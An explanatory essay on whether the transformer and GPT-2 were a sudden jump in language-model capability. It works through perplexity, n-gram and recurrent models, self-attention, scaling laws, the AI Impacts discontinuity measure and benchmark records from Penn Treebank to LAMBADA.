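# Did GPT-2 and the Transformer Mark a Sudden Jump in Language-Model Capability?

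## Language models before GPT-2, and what would count as a jump

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. After "she poured the tea into a", a good model gives "cup" a high probability and "because" almost none. It can also generate text by repeatedly drawing a word at random according to these probabilities and adding it to the end. For decades engineers mostly wanted language models as parts of other systems, such as speech recognisers and spelling correctors. In June 2017 a team working mostly at Google published a new neural-network design, the transformer. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer whose paragraphs struck many readers as far better than anything a program had generated before.

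Whether the transformer or GPT-2 departed from the earlier trend depends partly on how we measure progress. We need a score that can compare old and new models, and a rule for distinguishing a jump from a year of somewhat faster progress than usual.

### Scoring a prediction

A model's probability for a whole text follows from its probabilities for single words. By the chain rule of probability, a text of m words has the probability

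P(w₁ w₂ … wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Of two models, the better one gives the higher probability to a text that was in neither model's training data. Raw probability makes an awkward score, though, because every extra word multiplies it by a number below one, and long texts always come out worse than short ones. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and dividing by m turns the sum into an average. With the sign reversed to make it positive, the result is the cross-entropy, the average prediction error per word:

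H = −(1/m) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)]

If the logarithms are base 2, H is measured in bits and perplexity is 2 to the power H. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity is e to the power H. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), illustrates this with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. The test text is "red red red red blue". Model A gives every word a probability of one third. Model B was trained on text in which red was common, and gives red 0.8 and blue and green 0.1 each. Model B therefore gives the text a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.041.

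| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the test text | 0.0041 | 0.0410 |
| Cross-entropy (bits per word) | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| Perplexity | 3 | 1.89 |
| Bits per character | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. Model B has the lower perplexity here because the test text resembles its training text. On "green green green green blue", its perplexity would be 10, far worse than model A's 3.

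The last row of the table spreads the same total error over characters instead of words. The test text has 20 characters, counting the spaces, and model B's total error is 4.61 bits, which makes 0.23 bits per character. In general:

bits per character = (words ÷ characters) × log₂(perplexity per word)

This second unit is useful because the characters in a text stay the same however a model divides it. Some models predict whole words, some characters, and some fragments in between; "token" is the general name for whatever unit a model predicts. Jurafsky and Martin warn that two models' perplexities are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical.

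The choice of unit also affects how big an improvement looks. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored context, 170 for the one that used a single preceding word, and 109 for the one that used two. The first improvement is thirteen times the size of the second in perplexity (792 points against 61), but only about four times in bits per word (2.5 against 0.64). A sharp jump on a plot of language-modelling progress may therefore look fairly modest if the plot uses the other unit.

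### N-gram models, recurrent networks and transformers

Those three Wall Street Journal models are n-gram models, the simplest kind. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of what followed the previous n−1 words in some body of text. It ignores everything earlier, an assumption that makes it a Markov model. A bigram model (n = 2) needs only a table of word pairs. Jurafsky and Martin give one for 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. In this extract each number counts how often the column word followed the row word:

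| | want | to | eat | chinese | food | lunch | All uses of the row word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 827 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,533 |
| want | 0 | 608 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 927 |
| to | 0 | 4 | 686 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2,417 |
| eat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 42 | 746 |
| chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 1 | 158 |
| food | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1,093 |

Dividing a count by its row total gives a probability. "Want" follows "i" with probability 827/2,533, or 0.33. A random walk through the table might start at "i" and move to "want" (0.33), then "to" (0.66), "eat" (0.28), "chinese" (0.02) and "food" (0.52), producing "i want to eat chinese food". Another walk could produce "i want chinese food to eat lunch". Every neighbouring pair in that sentence occurs in the data, but the sentence as a whole is incoherent because nothing in the table connects "lunch" with the "chinese food" three words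 earlier.

Longer windows help, up to a point. A trigram model of Shakespeare's works produced "This shall forbid it should be branded, if renown made it empty", which at least sounds right. A model of four-word sequences begins to copy its source. The collected works contain fewer than 900,000 words, while a vocabulary of 29,066 words allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, so almost all of them never occur. After "It cannot be" the model has only seven possible next words, and one of its sampled sentences was a line from *King John*.

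Gaps in the table do more harm when the model has to score new text. A single unseen sequence gives the whole text a probability of zero, which leaves perplexity undefined. Builders of n-gram models therefore use smoothing, which moves some probability from frequent sequences to unseen ones. The crudest version adds one to every count, which in the restaurant data cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. Better methods exist, but they all still rely on a table in which "cat" and "dog" are unrelated entries.

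Neural networks deal with that weakness by turning each word into a list of numbers, a vector, and training pushes words that occur in similar contexts towards similar vectors. What the network picks up about "cat" then carries over in part to "dog". A recurrent network also does away with the fixed window. It reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed length that summarises everything so far:

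hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at step t, and F is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. A last layer converts hₜ into probabilities for the next token. The first word of a page can in principle affect the prediction of the five-hundredth, but only if information about it survives hundreds of updates. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) explains that plain recurrent networks have difficulty with such long-range dependencies.

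Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a remedy for this. Beside the hidden state it keeps a memory cell, and three gates control the cell. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

cₜ = forgetₜ × cₜ₋₁ + inputₜ × candidateₜ

hₜ = outputₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate sets how much new information enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state (tanh squeezes values to between −1 and 1). If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37 percent of a stored value is left after 100 tokens, while at 0.9 almost nothing is left. Training can push the forget gates towards 1 for information worth keeping.

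The summary still has a fixed size however long the text is, and the steps still have to happen in order, since hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) singled out the second limit. A calculation in which each step needs the previous result makes poor use of computer chips that can do thousands of operations at once.

Their transformer drops recurrence altogether and relies on self-attention, in which each position in the text draws directly on other positions. From the vector at each position the network computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key (multiply the numbers pair by pair, then add) gives a score for how much the second position should matter to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and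 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the average of the values under those weights. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices Q, K and V puts the whole operation on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The divisor √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it, long keys would produce scores so large that the softmax would put nearly all its weight on one key, leaving almost no signal for training.

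A model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token. The transformer's decoder, the half that generates text, therefore sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. With this mask, the model can make a prediction at every position of a training text in one pass. It still generates new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The design also runs several attention "heads" in parallel, applies a small ordinary network at each position, and adds a signal that marks word order, which averaging would otherwise lose. The 2017 model's decoder had six such layers.

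For a text of n tokens and vectors of length d, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations, while a recurrent layer takes on the order of n × d². Self-attention therefore needs fewer operations only when n is smaller than d. But the number of steps that must run in sequence no longer grows with n, and neither does the number of steps needed to pass information between two distant words. In an LSTM, both grow in proportion to n.

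### From 1948 to 2019

The idea of next-word prediction is about as old as the electronic computer. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) built n-gram samples of English by hand. For the letter-pair version, he opened a book at random and copied a letter, then opened it at another page, read until he found that letter, and copied the one after it. He repeated this step with each new letter. The same method with words produced text that included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon remarked that his samples had reasonable structure over about twice the range used to construct them. He stopped at word pairs because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work.

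Three years later, Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* measured how predictable English is for people. A person guessed a passage letter by letter and learned after each guess whether it was right. Given the 100 preceding letters, the subject guessed the next one on the first attempt 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses each letter took, Shannon calculated bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter on the remaining uncertainty. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the uncertainty would be 4.76 bits per letter. Using the frequencies of single letters reduces it to 4.03, pairs to 3.32 and triples to 3.1. The samples were small, and Shannon noted considerable sampling error. Still, the experiment put human readers and statistical tables on the same scale, bits per character, and showed how much of the predictability of English depends on more context than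 a few letters.

N-gram systems then grew with the supply of text. By 2006 Google had compiled counts of five-word sequences from a trillion words of web pages. Researchers were also developing neural alternatives. Jeffrey Elman described the simple recurrent network in 1990, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model that, like n-gram models, used a fixed window of preceding words, but represented them as learned vectors. LSTMs later dominated neural language modelling until the transformer arrived.

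The 2017 transformer was a translation system. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier entry, a combination of several models, scored 26.4. OpenAI applied the design to plain language modelling in 2018 with GPT, short for Generative Pre-trained Transformer and now usually called GPT-1. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word over a large body of text, then trained it a little more on each task. This recipe was older than GPT-1. Li credits it to ULMFiT, an LSTM from the same year, and the GPT-2 paper traces the transfer of recurrent networks from one task to another back to 2015. So GPT-1's main change was to use a transformer instead of a recurrent network.

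GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and a context of 512 tokens, which is how much earlier text the model could use. GPT-2 kept most of the design and made it bigger. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes a network with 48 layers, 1,542 million parameters (thirteen times as many as GPT-1), a context of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257. The training data also changed. Earlier projects had mostly used a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. The OpenAI researchers built a new collection, WebText, from 45 million links that Reddit users had posted and that had earned at least three points of approval there. After removing duplicates, poor pages and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. That is roughly seven billion words, less than a hundredth of what Google had used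 for its counts of five-word sequences thirteen years earlier, so the quantity of text did not set GPT-2 apart from everything before it.

Radford and colleagues trained four models in this style, from 117 million parameters up to the full size, and reported that performance across tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Researchers later fitted formulas to regularities of this kind, called scaling laws. The basic form is

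L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the cross-entropy, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the lowest possible cross-entropy, which even a perfect predictor would have because human writing is not fully predictable. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula also gives the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute.

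The returns diminish smoothly. If α is 0.3, increasing the parameters thirteenfold, as from GPT-1 to GPT-2, would cut the middle term by slightly more than half and leave the other two unchanged. A bigger budget moves a developer along such a curve, while a better design produces a different curve, with smaller constants or larger exponents. Since both lower L, we can't tell from the score alone whether an improvement came from budget or design.

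### How to measure a discontinuity

Words like "leap" and "breakthrough" are no help here, because almost any new record attracts them. A definition with numbers in it comes from a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and measures it by how many years early the progress came:

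discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier rate per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

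Whether a new result counts as a jump depends largely on how the earlier rate of progress is defined. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and does not count a point as a jump if it has fewer than two predecessors. A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, it is not surprising for a new point to miss the trend line.

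The assumed shape of a trend can greatly change how large a jump appears. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses the SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. The ship was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships used for comparison had grown along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which shoots upward as it nears a certain date, and the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend.

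Large discontinuities do happen. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But large discontinuities are uncommon, even among technologies with a reputation for sudden progress. AI Impacts picked 38 trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, and 18 of them had no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. One of those 18 was the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018.

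AlexNet is the closest precedent for GPT-2. This neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, and many researchers date the deep-learning era from it. It mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images, while every entry in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25 percent. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump is three years if one extrapolates the raw error rate, four with its logarithm and six with its reciprocal. AI Impacts describes the trend's shape as entirely ambiguous because only two earlier contests define it, so none of the three figures deserves much trust on its own.

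Ten years of progress is a high bar for language models because the field is already moving fast, so each year brings a large improvement. If perplexity on some test had been falling by 10 percent a year, a model ten years ahead of the trend would have to cut it from 40 to about 14 in one step. A model five or six years ahead would not count as a discontinuity under this definition, but it could still be a major event.

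### What "was it a jump?" can mean

The transformer, a design from 2017, and GPT-2, a 2019 model that used it, need to be assessed separately. GPT-2 differs from a 2016 LSTM in architecture, size and training data, so a gap in performance between the two does not show how much the architecture contributed. The transformer may have been a modest improvement, and GPT-2 a startling one because OpenAI trained it on a larger scale. Or the jump may have come in 2017, and GPT-2 may only have been the first transformer that people outside the field noticed.

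Whether GPT-2 was a jump also depends on what is measured. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but the readers who were struck by GPT-2 were reacting to what it could do. Jurafsky and Martin note that the two usually improve together, but that better perplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, offers a parallel. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but the record for crossing the ocean was unaffected because no plane had the range. The first plane that did improved the record about fourfold. If a useful ability requires prediction to reach a certain quality first, it could appear just as abruptly while perplexity improves smoothly.

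Whether a result looks like a jump also depends on the horizontal axis. AI Impacts uses years, the natural unit for working out how much warning the world gets. Training compute is fairer for judging whether a method is better. If a laboratory uses a hundred times as much compute as any before it, its model may score far above the earlier trend when scores are plotted by date, yet exactly on the trend when they are plotted by compute. A more efficient design tested only at a small scale could beat the compute trend without standing out by date.

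This second kind of progress is measured by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's training compute would have to grow to match a newer method. The translation results in Vaswani and colleagues' paper give a rough idea of it. On English to German, Google's earlier recurrent system scored 24.6 after 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the smaller transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of that compute, so the gain on that test was at least seven. On English to French, the same transformer scored 38.1 against the recurrent system's 39.9, but used less than a fortieth of the compute, and a gain can't be calculated from those two results. The systems also differed in more than their architecture, so without a controlled experiment, such figures are limited evidence about the transformer itself.

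A single jump ahead of the trend is different from a lasting increase in the rate of progress, though Grace observes that many discontinuities turn out to be the first sign of a faster trend. The tallest human structures took seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century the record was 146.5 metres. Printing sped up European book production without one dramatic year, as the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. AI Impacts recognises a new and faster trend only after two fast points in a row, so whether a model counts as the start of one depends in part on what came after it. A lasting change is especially worth considering for the transformer because its clearest advantage was that training could use many processors at once. Such a design might barely improve on existing records in its first year and still make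 every later increase in spending more productive.

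## What the benchmark records show

Researchers compare language models on shared datasets, each with a fixed training text and test text. Four have published records that run from well before the transformer up to GPT-2. They differ in size and in how much connected text they contain.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Training text | Connected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Wall Street Journal articles, heavily simplified | 929,000 words | whole articles |
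| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia articles | 103 million words | whole articles, 3,600 words on average |
| One Billion Word | news sentences in random order | about 800 million words | single sentences, about 27 words on average |
| enwik8 | a raw Wikipedia file, markup included | 90 million characters | whole articles |

Scores on the first three are perplexities per word. Scores on enwik8 are in bits per character.

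Some of the records were set by models that adapted to the test text as they processed it. A word that has appeared once in a document is much more likely to appear again. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8 percent of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers, but only 0.0037 percent of Wikipedia as a whole. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) describes a cache that stores a network's recent hidden states, each with the word that followed it. When a similar state comes up again, the cache raises the probability of the stored word. This cut an LSTM's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 48.7 to 40.8 without any further training. Dynamic evaluation goes further and keeps training the model on the test text it has already predicted. Both methods are legitimate, since the model gives its probabilities before it receives each word. But *Fast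 Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization* (Rae, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model in real use may never receive the correct next words.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, and NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public leaderboard, collected most of the scores below.

| Dataset | Date | Model | Transformer? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2012 | recurrent network with five-gram model and cache | no | 90.3 |
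| | Sept 2014 | LSTM | no | 78.4 |
| | Nov 2016 | recurrent network from an automated design search | no | 64.0 |
| | Aug 2017 | LSTM with cache | no | 52.8 |
| | Nov 2017 | LSTM with dynamic evaluation | no | 47.7 |
| | Sept 2018 | LSTM with dynamic evaluation | no | 46.5 |
| | Feb 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | yes | 35.8 |
| WikiText-103 | Dec 2016 | LSTM with cache | no | 40.8 |
| | Dec 2016 | gated convolutional network | no | 37.2 |
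| | Mar 2018 | quasi-recurrent network | no | 33.0 |
| | Mar 2018 | LSTM with cache and test-time adaptation | no | 29.2 |
| | Sept 2018 | Baevski and Auli's model | yes | 20.5 |
| | Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL | yes | 18.3 |
| | Feb 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | yes | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word | Dec 2013 | recurrent network with nine-gram model | no | 51.3 |
| | Feb 2016 | LSTM | no | 30.0 |
| | Feb 2016 | ten LSTMs combined with an n-gram-like model | no | 23.7 |
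| | Jan 2017 | recurrent mixture of experts (best single model) | no | 28.0 |
| | Sept 2018 | Baevski and Auli's model (best single model) | yes | 24.1 |
| | Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL | yes | 21.8 |
| | Feb 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot (not a record) | yes | 42.2 |
| enwik8 | 2016 | recurrent highway network | no | 1.27 |
| | Sept 2017 | LSTM variant with dynamic evaluation | no | 1.08 |
| | Mar 2018 | LSTM (best recurrent network without adaptation) | no | 1.23 |
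| | Aug 2018 | 64-layer transformer | yes | 1.06 |
| | Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL | yes | 0.99 |
| | Feb 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | yes | 0.93 |

### Penn Treebank and the case for smooth progress

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, used records like these to argue that the transformer had made little visible difference to text prediction. He relied mostly on Penn Treebank because it seemed to have a lot of good data. He argued that progress on it had been roughly smooth since at least 2014 and continued at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models were coming out. He thought the other datasets looked much the same. GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, fell below the line on his chart, but he estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same level in another year or two. Barnett allowed that progress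 might have sped up after 2017 in a way that is hard to see, since his data went back only to about 2013.

Progress on Penn Treebank sped up, but hardly enough to count as a sudden jump. Perplexity fell by about 9 percent a year between the records of September 2014 and November 2016, and by about 16 percent a year from then to September 2018.

The trouble is that every one of those records belongs to a recurrent network. The later ones build on the LSTM from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), to which other researchers added better output layers and dynamic evaluation. Transformer-XL, the strongest transformer of January 2019, scored only 54.5 on Penn Treebank, and the top places on NLP-progress still belong to recurrent networks as late as 2022. So the smooth curve through 2017 and 2018 is a history of LSTM research. A jump caused by the transformer could not have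 appeared on it, because no transformer held the record until GPT-2. What we can infer from Penn Treebank is narrower: with under a million words to train on, the new design had no clear advantage. (Barnett's critics also object that perplexity is the wrong thing to measure, which is a separate dispute.)

### The first transformer record on WikiText-103

WikiText-103 is a better test of Barnett's view, since it has a hundred times as much training text and transformers did take the record. The first version of *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, September 2018) reported a perplexity of 20.51, against a previous best of 29.2. Later papers quote a better score for Baevski and Auli's model, 18.65 in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) and 18.7 in *GNN-LM* (2021), which can make the drop look bigger, from 29 to 19.

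The AI Impacts formula converts the drop in perplexity into years of progress. The natural logarithm of perplexity is a sensible scale because it turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. The earlier trend can be taken to run from the 37.2 reported in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* in December 2016 to Rae and colleagues' 29.2 in March 2018, about 1.25 years later. The transformer result came half a year after that.

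earlier rate = (ln 37.2 − ln 29.2) ÷ 1.25 = (3.616 − 3.374) ÷ 1.25 = 0.194 per year

gain = ln 29.2 − ln 20.51 = 3.374 − 3.021 = 0.353

discontinuity = 0.353 ÷ 0.194 − 0.5 = 1.3 years

The first transformer was therefore a little over a year ahead of trend, but that figure depends heavily on which earlier models the trend includes. Grave and colleagues' LSTM also dates from December 2016, and a trend that starts from it is much steeper. Baevski and Auli used neither a cache nor test-time adaptation. If models that used either are left out, the last record before theirs is the 33.0 in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018). The same calculation works for One Billion Word and enwik8, except that enwik8 results are in bits per character, which need no logarithm.

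| First transformer result | Earlier trend | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103: 20.5 | 37.2 to 29.2 | 1.3 |
| | 40.8 (LSTM with cache) to 29.2 | 0.8 |
| | 48.7 (plain LSTM) to 29.2 | 0.4 |
| | 37.2 to 33.0, no cache or adaptation | 4.5 |
| enwik8: 1.06 | 1.27 to 1.23, no adaptation | about 7 |
| | 1.27 to 1.08, adaptation allowed | −0.8 |
| One Billion Word: 24.1 | 51.3 to 28.0, single models only | −0.9 |

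The two enwik8 figures differ the most. Excluding results that use dynamic evaluation, recurrent networks barely improved between 2016 and early 2018, and the 64-layer transformer was about seven years ahead of their trend. That estimate dates the 1.27 result to mid-2016, and a later date would shrink the gap. If dynamic evaluation is included, the transformer was slightly behind the trend, since an LSTM variant had reached 1.08 almost a year earlier. On One Billion Word, the first transformer was behind the trend for single models and didn't beat the 2016 ensemble of ten LSTMs either.

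None of these figures reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, but none is very reliable on its own because the earlier series are so short. WikiText-103 dates from 2016, and its pre-transformer history consists of a handful of results over about fifteen months. Scores on a new dataset also tend to improve quickly just because people learn to tune their models for it. Grave and colleagues' plain LSTM had a perplexity of 48.7, while Rae and colleagues got 36.4 from a larger plain LSTM after trying 96 configurations. This improved log perplexity by 0.29 without a new architecture, not far short of the 0.353 improvement that came with the transformer.

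Baevski and Auli also changed more than the architecture. They tried eight ways of converting words to vectors and back, with the same self-attention layers each time. The plainest version scored 24.92. The version that scored 20.51 gave frequent words longer vectors than rare ones and used the same vectors for input and output. These choices account for more than half of the gain over 29.2, measured on a log scale, although Merity and colleagues' network already had a related output layer. Baevski and Auli trained for 30 hours on eight Nvidia V100 chips, whereas Merity and colleagues trained for 12 hours on one chip of the same generation, a twentieth of the chip time.

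Still, size and tuning don't explain the whole gap. Dai and colleagues trained a smaller Transformer-XL with 151 million parameters, the same number as Merity and colleagues' network. It scored 24.0, compared with 33.0 for that network. The records give good reason to think the transformer was better on long, connected text, but we can't tell from them by how much.

### GPT-2 against the earlier records

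Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 and three smaller versions of it zero-shot, that is, without training them on any of the benchmarks. Besides the four datasets above, they used WikiText-2 (a version of WikiText-103 with only two million training words), text8 (Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces), the Children's Book Test (choosing a missing word from ten candidates) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage from a novel).

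| Benchmark | Earlier record | 117M | 345M | 762M | GPT-2 (1,542M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 (perplexity) | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word (perplexity) | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |
| enwik8 (bits per byte) | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
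| text8 (bits per character) | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| LAMBADA (perplexity) | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
| LAMBADA (accuracy, %) | 59.23 | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns (accuracy, %) | 85.7 | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 |
| Children's Book Test, names (accuracy, %) | 82.3 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.05 |

GPT-2 beat the earlier record on every benchmark except One Billion Word, where it did worse than an LSTM from early 2016. Its improvement in perplexity ranged from 4 percent on WikiText-103 to more than tenfold on LAMBADA. The smallest GPT-2 model, which is the size of GPT-1, did not beat the records on Penn Treebank, WikiText-103, enwik8 or text8, so beating those took a larger model as well as new training data. On WikiText-103, even the 762-million-parameter model did not beat the record.

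That dataset gives the cleanest calculation for GPT-2, because transformers already held the record. Dai and colleagues posted Transformer-XL on 9 January 2019, five weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The earlier trend runs from 37.2 in December 2016 to Transformer-XL's 18.3 in January 2019, a span of about 2.05 years.

earlier rate = (ln 37.2 − ln 18.3) ÷ 2.05 = 0.709 ÷ 2.05 = 0.346 per year

gain = ln 18.3 − ln 17.48 = 0.046

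discontinuity = 0.046 ÷ 0.346 − 0.10 = 0.03 years

GPT-2 was about 12 days ahead of trend. It was 1.8 years ahead of the pre-transformer trend, in which perplexity fell from 37.2 to 29.2, but Baevski and Auli's model and Transformer-XL had already achieved most of that lead.

The choice of earlier records matters even more on Penn Treebank. GPT-2 was 1.6 years ahead of the trend from 2014 to September 2018, and 1.1 years ahead of a trend that starts in November 2016. A trend based only on the last two major results, 47.7 in November 2017 and 46.5 in September 2018, puts it 8.8 years ahead, because LSTM records had nearly stopped improving. The longer series is a better guide to the usual pace. It puts GPT-2 one or two years ahead, similar to Barnett's figure for GPT-3.

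GPT-2 looks most like a leap on LAMBADA, a dataset of passages, 4.6 sentences long on average, whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. Radford and colleagues give the earlier record as a perplexity of 99.8 and credit it to Grave and colleagues. But Grave and colleagues report 138 on LAMBADA and 99.9 on text8, so the 99.8 looks like a mix-up. With 138 as the earlier record, GPT-2's improvement is a factor of 16 instead of 12.

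The earlier results were weak, however. Grave and colleagues' LSTM had a perplexity of 4,088 on LAMBADA before they added a cache. The cache helped so much because the answer already appears in over 83 percent of the passages they tested on. The best score in the dataset's original paper, also from 2016, was 768. The record therefore fell from 768 to 138 within a year, and GPT-2 arrived about half a year later than that trend would predict. The trend is clearly a poor basis for extrapolation, but it is the only one available.

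GPT-2's advantage on LAMBADA is also much smaller in accuracy than in perplexity. It picked the right word 52.66 percent of the time. Most of its errors were words that could reasonably continue the sentence but not end it, so Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words such as "the", which raised accuracy to 63.24 percent. The earlier record was 59.23 percent, from a system that could choose only among words already in the passage.

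### Why the datasets disagree

Results differ between benchmarks partly because some let a model use more context than others. Dai and colleagues estimated that extra text kept improving predictions up to about 900 words back for Transformer-XL, 500 for a quasi-recurrent network and 400 for an LSTM of similar size. A model can use this longer context on WikiText-103 but not on One Billion Word, where the sentences are in random order and only earlier words in the same sentence help predict the next one. Radford and colleagues attribute GPT-2's poor result on One Billion Word partly to this shuffling and partly to the size of the dataset, which gave competing models plenty of text to learn from. But Transformer-XL set a record on One Billion Word, so long context can't be the transformer's only advantage.

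Researchers also differ in how much context they supply during testing. Baevski and Auli scored every word in blocks of up to 512 tokens, so the first words of each block had almost no context. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2021) scored only the last 128 tokens of each 512-token window on WikiText-103, so every scored word had at least 384 tokens before it. The same model will get a better score under the second method.

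Preprocessing is a bigger problem for GPT-2. The standard version of the Penn Treebank is in lower case and has almost no punctuation. The letter N replaces every number, and a placeholder replaces every word outside the 10,000 most common. A model trained on this text learns its conventions quickly, but GPT-2 was trained on ordinary web pages, where the placeholder occurred only 26 times in 40 billion bytes. Radford and colleagues wrote "de-tokenizers", reversible programs that turn the benchmark text back into something closer to normal writing. They then divided GPT-2's total error by the number of words in the original benchmark, which keeps the unit the same. The de-tokenizers improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. Without even a 2.5-point gain, its 17.48 on WikiText-103 would have been about 20, and Transformer-XL would have kept the record.

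"Zero-shot" makes GPT-2's results sound more impressive than they are in one respect. GPT-2 was not trained on the benchmarks, which is a real handicap, but it had trained on roughly seven thousand times as much text as Penn Treebank contains. The effect of training text is clear from WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which share the same test articles. GPT-2 scored about the same on both, 18.34 and 17.48, but it cut the WikiText-2 record by more than half and barely beat the WikiText-103 record. This is almost entirely because the earlier models had only two million words to train on for WikiText-2, compared with 103 million for WikiText-103. GPT-2's large wins on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 are therefore mostly evidence that more training text helps, and provide little evidence about whether OpenAI had a better way of learning from it.

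Memorised test passages are a less likely explanation for GPT-2's scores. Radford and colleagues measured what share of the eight-word sequences in each test text also occurred in GPT-2's training data. For WikiText-103 the share was 2.4 percent, against 9.1 percent for the benchmark's own training text, so on this measure the overlap favoured models trained on that text. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap raised GPT-2's perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7.

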